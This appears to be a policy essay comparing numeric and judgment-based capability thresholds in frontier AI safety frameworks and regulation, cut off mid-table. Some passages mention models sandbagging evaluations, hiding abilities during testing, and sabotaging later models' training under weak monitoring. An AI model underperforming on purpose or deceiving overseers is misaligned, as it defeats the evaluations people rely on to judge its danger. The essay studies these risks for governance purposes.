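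Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, and sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It suggested computing power as an indicator of performance. Most companies were vaguer. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve frameworks at 10% or less on how often they required evaluations. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy for developers well behind the most capable models, works in a similar way to Naver's. Developers run low-cost evaluations until their models are no longer so far behind, then more thorough ones with stronger safeguards.

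A testing trigger is easier to set than a threshold for danger. If the trigger is too low, the company runs an assessment it did not need, which takes staff time and perhaps causes some delay. If it is too high, a dangerous model may go untested, so companies have good reason to set it low. Setting a danger threshold low is more of a burden, because each false alarm brings expensive safeguards or delays a release.

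### Numbers or binding commitments

Not everyone who calls for firmer lines wants numbers, though Stelling and colleagues come closest. They mainly object to thresholds that rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, and they would accept some non-numerical conditions. But they grade numerical thresholds separately, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on them.

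They also want each company to express the risk it will tolerate as a probability combined with a severity, which none of the companies does. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify what probability of such harm it would find unacceptable.

In mid-2026, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called for a "rules-based and enforceable" federal framework. ARI complained that over the previous two years each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments", with no outside requirement to stop them. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite falls within that period. ARI wants the government to have the final say over safety requirements, agencies to penalise developers who don't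 meet them, and independent assessors to verify compliance. Models would have to pass an evaluation before release.

None of ARI's conditions contains a numeric threshold. The government could restrict a model that posed "substantial risks to public safety", which is a standard in Kaplow's sense and about as open as a ban on excessive speed. ARI seems to use "rules-based" to mean that the decision should follow a fair and clearly defined procedure and that the consequences should not depend on "political whims". ARI had in mind a recent case in which, by its account, federal officials in practice limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI called this arrangement a de facto licensing scheme.

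The demand for precise thresholds is separate from the demand for binding ones. xAI's numbers were precise, but the company could remove them at any time. A law on ARI's model could bind every developer and still leave every threshold to someone's judgment. The argument about commercial pressure relies partly on both demands, since a number makes it easy to see that a company has broken its promise, but someone else has to impose consequences for breaking it. Until a law does that, a company's main reason to stick to its number is to avoid the embarrassment of abandoning it.

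### When the number is wrong

The strongest objection to fixing a number in advance is that whoever chooses it has not seen the model it will apply to, and may pick the wrong level or the wrong test. xAI may have done both with MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model that lied 49% of the time would have met xAI's condition. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the test "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the danger that a model acts on harmful aims of its own.

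Magic's trigger could fail in a different way. The company lists help with biological weapons as a potential danger, but a model might become dangerous in biology while still scoring below 50% on programming problems.

Stelling and colleagues concede that their grading can't detect badly set thresholds. A company could earn a good mark for defining its thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. A threshold set too high may even be worse than none, if managers treat a score below it as permission to go ahead despite other evidence of danger.

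Supporters of numbers reply that a company can correct a wrong number in public, whereas outsiders have little chance of detecting a lenient judgment. xAI's record gives them some support. Stelling and colleagues reported that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the hacking thresholds in the company's draft framework. They also noticed that the final framework, published a month after the release, omitted the draft's thresholds. That doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4. But if the draft had referred only to "significant" hacking ability, nobody could have made the comparison.

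Outsiders can see that a company has changed a number without knowing whether the change was justified. xAI may have dropped the MASK condition in 2026 because it had come to agree that the test was poor, or because it wanted more freedom. The June framework gives no reason. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should publish a log of changes with reasons, because without one outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a retreat.

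The reply is also weaker when a threshold is too lenient than when it is too strict. A company that sets a threshold too strictly loses some time and can raise it for the next model, but the public correction of a lenient one may come only after the company has released a dangerous model. A company could guard against this by treating its number as a minimum, as Anthropic did when it let an officer order extra assessments. That protects the public only if the people in charge are willing, when they have the most to lose by it, to be stricter than they promised.

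## The case for judged criteria

Supporters of judged criteria point out that nobody yet knows which score on which test marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. A company that fixes a number today is guessing, and it must later act on that guess even if it has learned better. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It therefore wants a developer whose model reaches a threshold to make "a strong argument" in writing that the model won't lead to catastrophe, using whatever evidence bears on the question.

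Other leading developers take a similar approach. The decision that a model has reached a threshold reflects "holistic judgment" under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind (2025) also describes its assessments as holistic.

### A clear answer to the wrong question

Anthropic came to this view after more than two years of working with thresholds. It had hoped that it would be clear when a model reached one, and that this would persuade other developers and governments to act as well. In February 2026 it reported that its preset levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

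Much of the ambiguity lay in the evidence, so more exact wording would not have resolved it. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the question. A pass mark on the quick tests would have given Anthropic a definite result, but only about how much biology the models knew.

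A score also depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. A model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under a fixed threshold, a model with a low score passes whatever the reason, whereas evaluators using judged criteria can consider why the score is low. OpenAI suggests that testers who suspect sandbagging either find a method that overcomes it or work from a cautious estimate of the model's real ability.

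Anthropic's revisions to its policy show how soon specific requirements can look mistaken. According to the policy's change log, the 2023 version would have automatically required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it originally had in mind, did not call for stronger safeguards, and it made the threshold a prompt for further testing instead.

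The same revision removed a sixfold safety buffer and a requirement to spend 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities, because new research could make such figures obsolete. Anthropic also dropped its three-month testing schedule, which had led staff to run evaluations often when they could have been making them more thorough.

Anthropic published specific requirements, found out what was wrong with them and corrected them publicly, so a supporter of numeric thresholds could argue that the system worked. But the corrections took thirteen months, and models may now change more in that time than they did then.

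Some dangers also depend on several factors, and no single test measures them all. Anthropic set one threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", meaning AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could do lasting damage, for example by manipulating the training of later models. The risk depends on the model's abilities, the systems it can reach, how closely people monitor it and whether it is inclined to deceive them. A very capable model with few permissions and constant monitoring may be safer than a weaker one with access to everything.

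Anthropic expects the argument for safety to rest at first on what its models can't do, and later on some combination of restricted access, monitoring and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive. A company could set a number for each of these, but someone would still have to decide how much good monitoring makes up for a more capable model. Diver found the same problem in assessing pilots, where a list of relevant factors was little help without weights.

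### The legal version of the argument

US Supreme Court justices Oliver Wendell Holmes and Benjamin Cardozo disagreed about whether drivers at railway crossings should be held to a fixed rule. Holmes thought a careful driver's duty was clear enough to make stopping and looking a rule. Cardozo answered with situations in which stopping to look would be unwise. At a blind curve, for instance, a driver who gets out to look may see nothing, and a train may arrive just as he drives onto the track. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) adds that Holmes might have replied that these cases were exceptions and that a rule is at least predictable, unlike a jury.

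Kaplow explains when Cardozo's approach takes less work. Negligence law, which holds people liable for harm they cause by carelessness, covers an enormous variety of accidents, and most kinds hardly ever happen. Kaplow points out that a lawmaker who tried to write a rule for each kind would waste most of the work on accidents that never occur. A court that applies a duty of reasonable care has to study only accidents that actually happen.

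A standard is also easier to keep current, since whoever applies it can use what people know at the time. A duty of reasonable care written before brake lights existed would cover a driver with broken ones today.

AI partly fits this picture. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic says each of these abilities brought new risks, which thresholds written for chat programs could easily have missed. Unlike rare accidents, however, some questions come up with every new model, such as whether it can help a novice make a known pathogen. Kaplow's point about variety therefore supports judged criteria more strongly for dangers that nobody has yet described than for those already in most frameworks.

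In *Rules and Principles* (2002), John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, questioned Kaplow and Holmes's shared assumption that rules give people more certainty in advance. By principles he meant broadly worded commands, close to what Kaplow calls standards. He accepted that rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable and doesn't involve large economic interests, but argued that principles can give more when it is complex, changing and backed by large economic interests.

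Tax law shows how that could happen. If a rule taxes interest payments, banks have a reason to invent a payment that does the same job but falls outside the definition. The legislature widens the definition, the banks invent something else, and after twenty years there are hundreds of provisions whose interaction even specialists dispute. Each provision is exact, but nobody can be sure how they apply together to a new product. Under the principle that any return on lending money is taxable, some cases would be uncertain, but someone designing a disguised loan could be fairly confident that the tax applied.

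Frontier AI is complex and changes quickly, and the companies that build it have a great deal of money at stake, so it looks like the kind of conduct Braithwaite had in mind. But a principle gives certainty only if the people who apply it understand it in much the same way. Tax offices and courts can develop a shared understanding over many cases, and taxpayers don't decide their own cases, whereas AI developers mostly do. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment. Braithwaite's argument therefore supports judged criteria applied by a common outside judge better than it supports those that companies now apply to themselves.

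### What two frameworks leave to judgment

Anthropic organizes version 3.0 of its policy around four capability thresholds. For each one, it lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The threshold for known kinds of weapons covers AI systems with "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

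Someone has to decide how much help is significant and how much potential is serious. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of "basic", but it doesn't specify what the help should be compared with, which could be a library, a search engine or an earlier chatbot.

Anthropic's policy also leaves the required safeguards partly unspecified. For its own models, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which include automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls for each level, but Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models.

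The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers three areas, still appears to be in force. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, much of which dates back to 2023 according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But OpenAI still linked to its announcement of the 2025 version when it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, and it doesn't seem to have published a replacement since.

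| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
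| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI's biology threshold for High depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". That wording is hardly clearer than the 2023 phrase that Pistillo criticised. But OpenAI has specified in advance that a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and that the help is measured against the tools available in 2021.

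The fixed 2021 baseline matters because small improvements can add up. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the tools already on sale, including its own earlier models, a series of models could together take novices all the way to a weapon without any one of them providing meaningful help. Assessors still have to estimate what a novice with a search engine could have done in 2021, and judge how much more counts as "meaningful".

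OpenAI does use numbers in its assessments. Before release, each model the framework covers goes through automated tests. For each test, the company has chosen beforehand an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide whether the model has reached that level, or ask for more evidence from expert testers or laboratory studies.

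OpenAI doesn't publish the indicative values in the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework gives no details of the tests. Outsiders can learn from it what OpenAI is worried about, but they couldn't work out from a set of scores what the company would decide.

### Precision and the promise to pause

A company can make a capability threshold less precise without weakening what it promises to do when a model reaches it, and it can weaken the promise without making the threshold less precise. Anthropic has done both, at different times, so reading its February 2026 rewrite as a single retreat from firm commitments to vague ones confuses two kinds of change.

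In October 2024 Anthropic made its policy less precise. It stopped relying on evaluations that its board had approved in advance and instead required a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

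In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level. It had previously promised to do so whether or not other companies did the same, with an exception if a competitor had already reached the same capabilities with weaker protection. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it firmly promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically speed up AI research.

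- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that the risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until it matches them.

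Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases as well, which commits it only to considering a pause.

Since then Anthropic has made some thresholds more precise without restoring the old commitment. By July it had defined a doubling of AI progress with a worked example. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in that time, which is two years' normal growth. Anthropic also added a baseline to its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, comparing the model's help with what the best AI models of 2023 could provide.

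OpenAI's Critical level is loosely worded but comes with a firm promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, says publicly that it is doing so, and stays more protective than the other developer.

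Anthropic defends judged criteria by pointing to the state of the science, but it defends its weaker commitment by pointing to competition. In its view, if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research. It adds that future models may need some protection that no single company can provide. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

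Someone could accept either argument and reject the other. Even if every developer agreed to a binding pause, Anthropic would not know which biology score should trigger it, and competitors might ignore the result of even a perfect biology test.

Uncertainty about thresholds affects how hard it is to keep a promise to pause. Anthropic says that this uncertainty weakened its case for collective action, and without collective action a promise to pause alone is harder to keep. But a vague threshold can also make a strict promise easy to keep, since a company that decides for itself when a model is dangerous can always decide that none is.

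### Whether judged criteria amount to trust

The main objection from critics such as Stelling and colleagues is that terms like "strong argument" and "sufficiently minimize" do little to constrain the people who interpret them, and outsiders must trust those people to be honest and careful. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's assessment of a risk is adequate. At OpenAI, the leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

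Anthropic publishes the reasoning behind its judgments. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months that explains how its models could cause catastrophes, what the evidence shows, how much risk remains after safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The report must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if Anthropic adds little to the total risk because competitors have similar models. Readers of these reports can find errors that a test score would hide, such as a failure to consider a particular kind of attacker.

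Other measures are meant to make it harder for executives to fool themselves or anyone else. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees must receive the complete report. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In some cases, outside experts with no financial interest in the company must review the report and publish their opinion, including any disagreement.

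External review is compulsory when a report covers a model that has reached the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. Anthropic's own leaders judge whether a model has reached that threshold. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to require a review. Reviewers receive the report after executives have approved it, so their criticism can embarrass the company but can't block the approval. Anthropic is trying to move the review earlier. Its policy says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

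Defenders can also point out that numbers require trust in the developer that reports them. xAI measured its models' refusals on a private set of questions and their honesty on a modified public test, so outsiders had to rely on the company for both results. A number that outsiders cannot reproduce may be harder to challenge than a published argument, because it gives them less to examine.

The best evidence that a judged criterion can restrain a company comes from May 2025, when Anthropic put its stricter set of safeguards into effect. It has since described this as its general practice, saying that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it acted as though the model had. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*,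 2026). A company that treats doubt this way may act sooner than one waiting for a score to reach a fixed number.

Anthropic's policy at the time pushed it in that direction, because it required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. But Anthropic also says the May 2025 safeguards came at a reasonable cost. It expects safeguards for more capable models to be much harder to provide, and possibly impossible for one company acting alone.

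## The case for combining numbers and judgment

A developer can use fixed numbers in some parts of its safety framework and judgment in others. It has to decide when to test a model, how to tell whether the model is dangerous, which safeguards to add and what to report, and it may know much more about some of these than others. For example, a company that doesn't know which biology score marks real danger can still promise to report a security breach within three days. People who favour a combination would set fixed rules for the parts that are already understood, leave the rest to judgment, and adjust the balance as knowledge improves.

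The most developed argument for this is in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a handbook chapter that advises governments on regulating the most advanced AI. It sorts requirements by specificity, from principles in Braithwaite's sense, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules, such as an obligation to test models under a named protocol. A requirement's specificity is distinct from when its meaning is settled, as Diver's three laws for pilots showed, but in the chapter the two mostly coincide. When a government issues a principle, each company settles what it means by acting on it, and a regulator then checks whether that interpretation was acceptable.

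### Which parts to fix now

Schuett and colleagues took nine safety practices from a list that the British government published in 2023 and asked how specific a requirement for each should be.

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
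| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific | AI companies can adapt methods from other fields |
| Channels for reporting flaws | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in the model | Software companies have run such programmes for years |
| Security against theft | In between | Security agencies know a great deal, but some attacks on AI systems are new |
| Safety frameworks, including capability thresholds | Broad | The risks are poorly understood and experts disagree about safeguards |
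| Evaluations | Broad | Best practices do not exist yet |
| Preventing misuse | Broad | The most effective techniques keep changing |
| Controls on training data | Broad | Nobody knows the full range of risks that a dataset could create |
| Research on risks | Broad | Researchers disagree about priorities |

The chapter favors judged criteria for capability thresholds, at least for now. Schuett and colleagues would have the law require a developer to adopt a safety framework and describe its purpose and main components, without setting any thresholds. They doubt that legislators, regulators or the bodies that write technical specifications could do better, because most of the expertise is inside the companies. An outsider writing a testing protocol would not know which techniques draw the most out of a particular model, and might underestimate what it can do.

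Unlike the companies, they want a regulator that can reject a developer's judgment. They also expect the requirements to become more like rules over time.

### What would turn a principle into a rule

How specific a requirement should be depends on four things: whether people understand the risk well enough to trace the steps from a model to a harm, whether a particular behaviour would clearly reduce that risk, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the companies' interests differ from the public's. Under this approach, a biology threshold could become a number once researchers agreed on how a model helps someone make a weapon and on a test that measures that help.

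A company under commercial pressure may interpret a principle leniently, which favors rules, but it may also satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, which favors principles. Schuett and colleagues find it unclear which concern is stronger, and they rely on close supervision instead. Regulators might require a "safety case" before each release, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent third parties would test models and check that companies had followed their own policies, although using outside auditors also creates problems.

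The recommendations rest on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues concede that relying more on rules might be better if any of these assumptions fails. The most vulnerable is that regulators can assess a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. That seems right in general, just as a restaurant critic need not be able to cook. But it requires regulators who understand the evidence well enough to notice when a safety case is weak. Without them, a principles-based regime gives official approval to companies' judgments of themselves.

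Regulators sometimes move from rules to principles instead. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants, but these failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and critics also found them too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulators moved towards broader principles. Schuett and colleagues note that the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the American military had developed the technology, whereas in AI the industry knows more than the regulators.

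Since 2024 the European Union has built something close to the first stage of this plan, in which companies define their own risk tiers under official supervision. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and a panel of 60 independent experts will support it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. On 29 August the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of them about security and independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

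The early experience also supports a criticism of the plan. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office has to enforce the law using definitions that it barely controls and cannot easily compare, because developers still partly decide what compliance and safety mean. Access to the companies would help (Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside them), but she thinks the Office also needs to see the choices behind a company's claims, such as when it decided to stop testing. If she is right, supervisors have to find out what each company took the principles to mean before they can check compliance.

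A combination can take several forms, and three of them matter for capability thresholds: a trigger, a presumption and a codified precedent.

### A cheap number that triggers a judgment

A numeric trigger determines only whether a model must be closely assessed. The company picks a quantity it can measure early and easily, sets the trigger well below the level at which it expects danger, and promises a full assessment of any model that reaches it. The assessors then weigh all the evidence, and their conclusion determines the safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a fourfold rise in effective compute as a trigger, and OpenAI sends a model's results to its Safety Advisory Group when they reach its indicative thresholds.

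A numeric trigger limits expensive assessments to the models that need them. In the worked example, a full assessment under a judged criterion cost an extra $1.5 million. A company that would otherwise assess every model, and uses a trigger that exempts half of them, saves at least $0.75 million per model on average. The trigger also costs much less to specify than a numeric threshold that must mark the exact point of danger.

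Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, suits the earliest stage. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts but generally can't measure a model's abilities until the model exists. A developer could therefore use a compute figure to decide which training runs to watch, and automated test scores to decide which finished models go to the experts. This timing advantage doesn't establish how well compute tracks danger.

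California and New York use numeric thresholds to decide which AI developers their laws cover. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million have its fuller duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended in 2026 to use much the same tests.

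Beyond that point, developers have to use judgment. A large developer in California must assess whether its models pose a "catastrophic risk". The definition includes numbers, such as more than $1 billion in damage, but the risk must also be "foreseeable and material".

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows why it matters how lawmakers combine a number with other tests. A draft from May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing power to be about as capable as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. Because meeting either test was enough, the draft would have covered later models that reached the same abilities with less computing power.

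In the final version, the legislature replaced this alternative with an additional requirement that training cost more than $100 million. This requirement would have exempted models that became cheap to train, however capable they were. Both versions combined two tests, the earlier one to avoid missing dangerous models and the final one to avoid burdening harmless ones.

### A number that stands unless someone rebuts it

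A presumption gives the number more force, because reaching it settles the matter unless someone persuades a decision-maker otherwise. The European Union's AI Act identifies general-purpose models "with systemic risk" this way, and their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the procedure.

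1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates how much compute the model will use in total. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks.
2. The Commission presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition.
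3. The developer may argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof, and it should supply actual or forecast benchmark results along with any other information that bears on the model's abilities.
4. The Commission asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and gives reasons for accepting or rejecting them. The duties continue while it decides.
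5. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end. The developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

Two features of the procedure matter for anyone copying it. First, the duties continue during the argument, so a developer gains nothing by drawing it out. Second, the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. Making a highly capable model safe does not make it less capable, so its developer can use the safeguards only to fulfil the duties.

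The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It bases the decision on criteria that include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the size and quality of the training data, performance on benchmarks and the number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

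The numeric threshold gives a quick answer in ordinary cases, and the criterion behind it lets the Commission correct that answer in unusual ones. The figure of 10^25 stays the same until the Commission amends it, while the abilities of "the most advanced models" keep rising. If the leading models use a hundred times that much compute a few years from now, a developer whose model barely passed 10^25 would have a much better argument for an exception, and the Commission has indicated that it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. If instead better training methods let a small model match the leading ones, the Commission can designate it.

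The Commission applies another threshold even more loosely. Its guidelines consider a model "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model trained with ten times that many operations does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech, and a model trained with fewer than 10^23 does qualify if its abilities are unusually wide. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

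The number determines who owes the duties, while the developer first decides which safeguards are enough, and the Commission may review that decision. A company could still use the same design for a capability threshold. If a model scored above 50% on a biology test, the stronger safeguards would apply until reviewers showed in writing that the score was misleading, perhaps because the questions had leaked into the training data. Under a trigger, by contrast, a score of 53% would at first require only an assessment.

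A rebuttal should also need approval from someone other than the managers who want to release the model. In Europe, the Commission judges it. Inside a company, the same people might both make the rebuttal and accept it.

### Judgments that become rules

A codified precedent starts with judged cases and later turns them into a number. Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that gives novices "meaningful" help with a dangerous laboratory task. It finds that novices using its first model succeed twice as often as those using a search engine, judges this meaningful, and publishes the result with its reasons. The next model raises success by a third over the search engine, and reviewers compare it with the first case and decide that this is not meaningful help. After several such decisions, the company may notice that it has always drawn the line at around one and a half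 times the search-engine success rate. It can then write that number into its policy, along with the test used to measure success.

The company saves money, as Kaplow's model of precedent predicts. The number is also based on models people have examined, as a threshold fixed in 2023 could not have been. But a lenient first decision would also become a precedent.

The design depends on somebody publishing the early decisions in a form that others can compare. Martino Lena's proposed public taxonomy of developers' safety choices, including what they count as a conclusive evaluation, would help. It would make those choices visible without dictating them. The Commission's reasons for its rulings on rebuttals could serve a similar purpose if it published them.

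Turning the decisions into binding numbers is harder in American law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, a federal agency usually has to publish a proposed change, collect comments and respond to them, which takes from several months to several years. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. If Congress wrote a capability test in general words and didn't clearly authorise an agency to put a number on it, a developer could challenge the number in court. Legislators who want judgments to become rules should therefore give an agency that power in the original statute.

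### Whether prediction could make the choice unnecessary

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett went further in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). They argued that as prediction becomes easier, lawmakers will no longer have to choose between a rule that fits badly and a standard whose application nobody can foresee. A legislature would state a general aim, and software would translate it into a specific instruction for each situation, which they called a microdirective. For driving, the aim might be a sensible balance between safety and speed. The software would use the weather, the traffic and perhaps the driver's experience to set and display a speed limit for that driver at that moment. The driver would know the exact limit, as under a rule, and it would fit the circumstances as well as a good judge's decision.

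In Kaplow's terms, they expected the costs of prediction and adjudication to fall close to zero, along with the mistakes that come from writing a command for cases nobody has seen. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a system that examined a planned model and reported which safeguards the model would need.

Software needs many past cases with known outcomes to make prediction inexpensive. Drivers make many trips, and accidents are common enough to show which conditions are dangerous. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, each model differs from the last, and there is no record of catastrophes that software could use to learn which models would cause harm. Researchers would have to produce the data through expensive evaluations, such as laboratory trials with novices, and Anthropic's long trial did not settle even one question. Software can't make prediction inexpensive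 while the measurements it relies on remain expensive. Unlike road conditions, a model may also hide its abilities during testing.

Someone would also still have to make the general aim precise by telling the software how much risk of a catastrophe is worth accepting for the benefits of a new model, and companies have so far avoided stating such a figure. Casey and Niblett may be right about the long run, but for now their argument mainly supports triggers. If automated tests become cheaper, a developer can run them more often and set the triggers lower, and experts can spend their time on the models that the tests flag. The EU's requirement to estimate compute before training already gives developers an early, specific answer from a simple prediction, though it predicts the size of the training run.

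### When the trigger misses

Critics can object that combining numbers and judgment keeps the weaknesses of both. A number chosen in advance may be too high, in which case nobody makes the judgment that was supposed to correct it. When a model does reach the number, the people judging it may be as biased as they would have been without the number. The company has paid to specify a test and to assess its models, and a dangerous model can still get through at either stage.

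President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, shows how the first failure could happen. It defined the models of concern broadly, as those that performed well at tasks that threatened security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. But until the Department of Commerce issued a more detailed definition, developers of general-purpose models had to report a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with fewer operations could have met the broad definition without its developer having to report it.

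Such a miss could easily cost more than the trigger saves. In the worked example, the trigger saved $0.75 million per model. If wrongly clearing a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm, one extra miss per 1,333 models, compared with full assessments, would cancel the saving. No developer could show that its trigger's extra misses were rarer than that.

Supporters can reply that a trigger need not be the only route to a judgment. Anthropic let an officer order an assessment of a model that had reached neither trigger, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25, and the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 included an alternative to its compute threshold. With a second route, a wrong number delays the judgment but does not rule it out. Setting the number low also helps. Fully assessing every model, as the objection seems to favour, would lead staff to examine each one less carefully. Anthropic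 gave a similar reason for dropping its three-month testing schedule.

The reply is strongest where someone is looking for models that fall below the threshold but meet the judged criteria. The Commission can designate only models it knows about, and developers below the threshold have no duty to notify it. It depends on alerts from the scientific panel and on the AI Office's complaint and whistleblower tools. California has no comparable power of designation. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions in Senate Bill 53 every year and recommend changes, but a model below the 10^26 threshold stays outside the law until the legislature acts.

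## Whether a danger can be turned into a number

California's threshold of 10^26 operations measures the size of a training run, but the legislature is worried about catastrophe. Every numeric threshold has a similar gap between the quantity measured and the harm it stands for. To set a number, a company has to choose a quantity, check that it rises with the danger, and pick a value. If nobody can do that check, the company will have a clear rule based on a quantity that may not track the danger.

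*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three quantities on which a threshold could be set: training compute, a model's capabilities, and estimated risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Developers usually measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They can also run a controlled trial to measure how much a model helps people, and this measure falls somewhere between capabilities and risk. Quantities closer to the harm are generally harder to measure.

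| Quantity | Cost of setting a threshold | Cost of measuring a model | Too strict when | Too lenient when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
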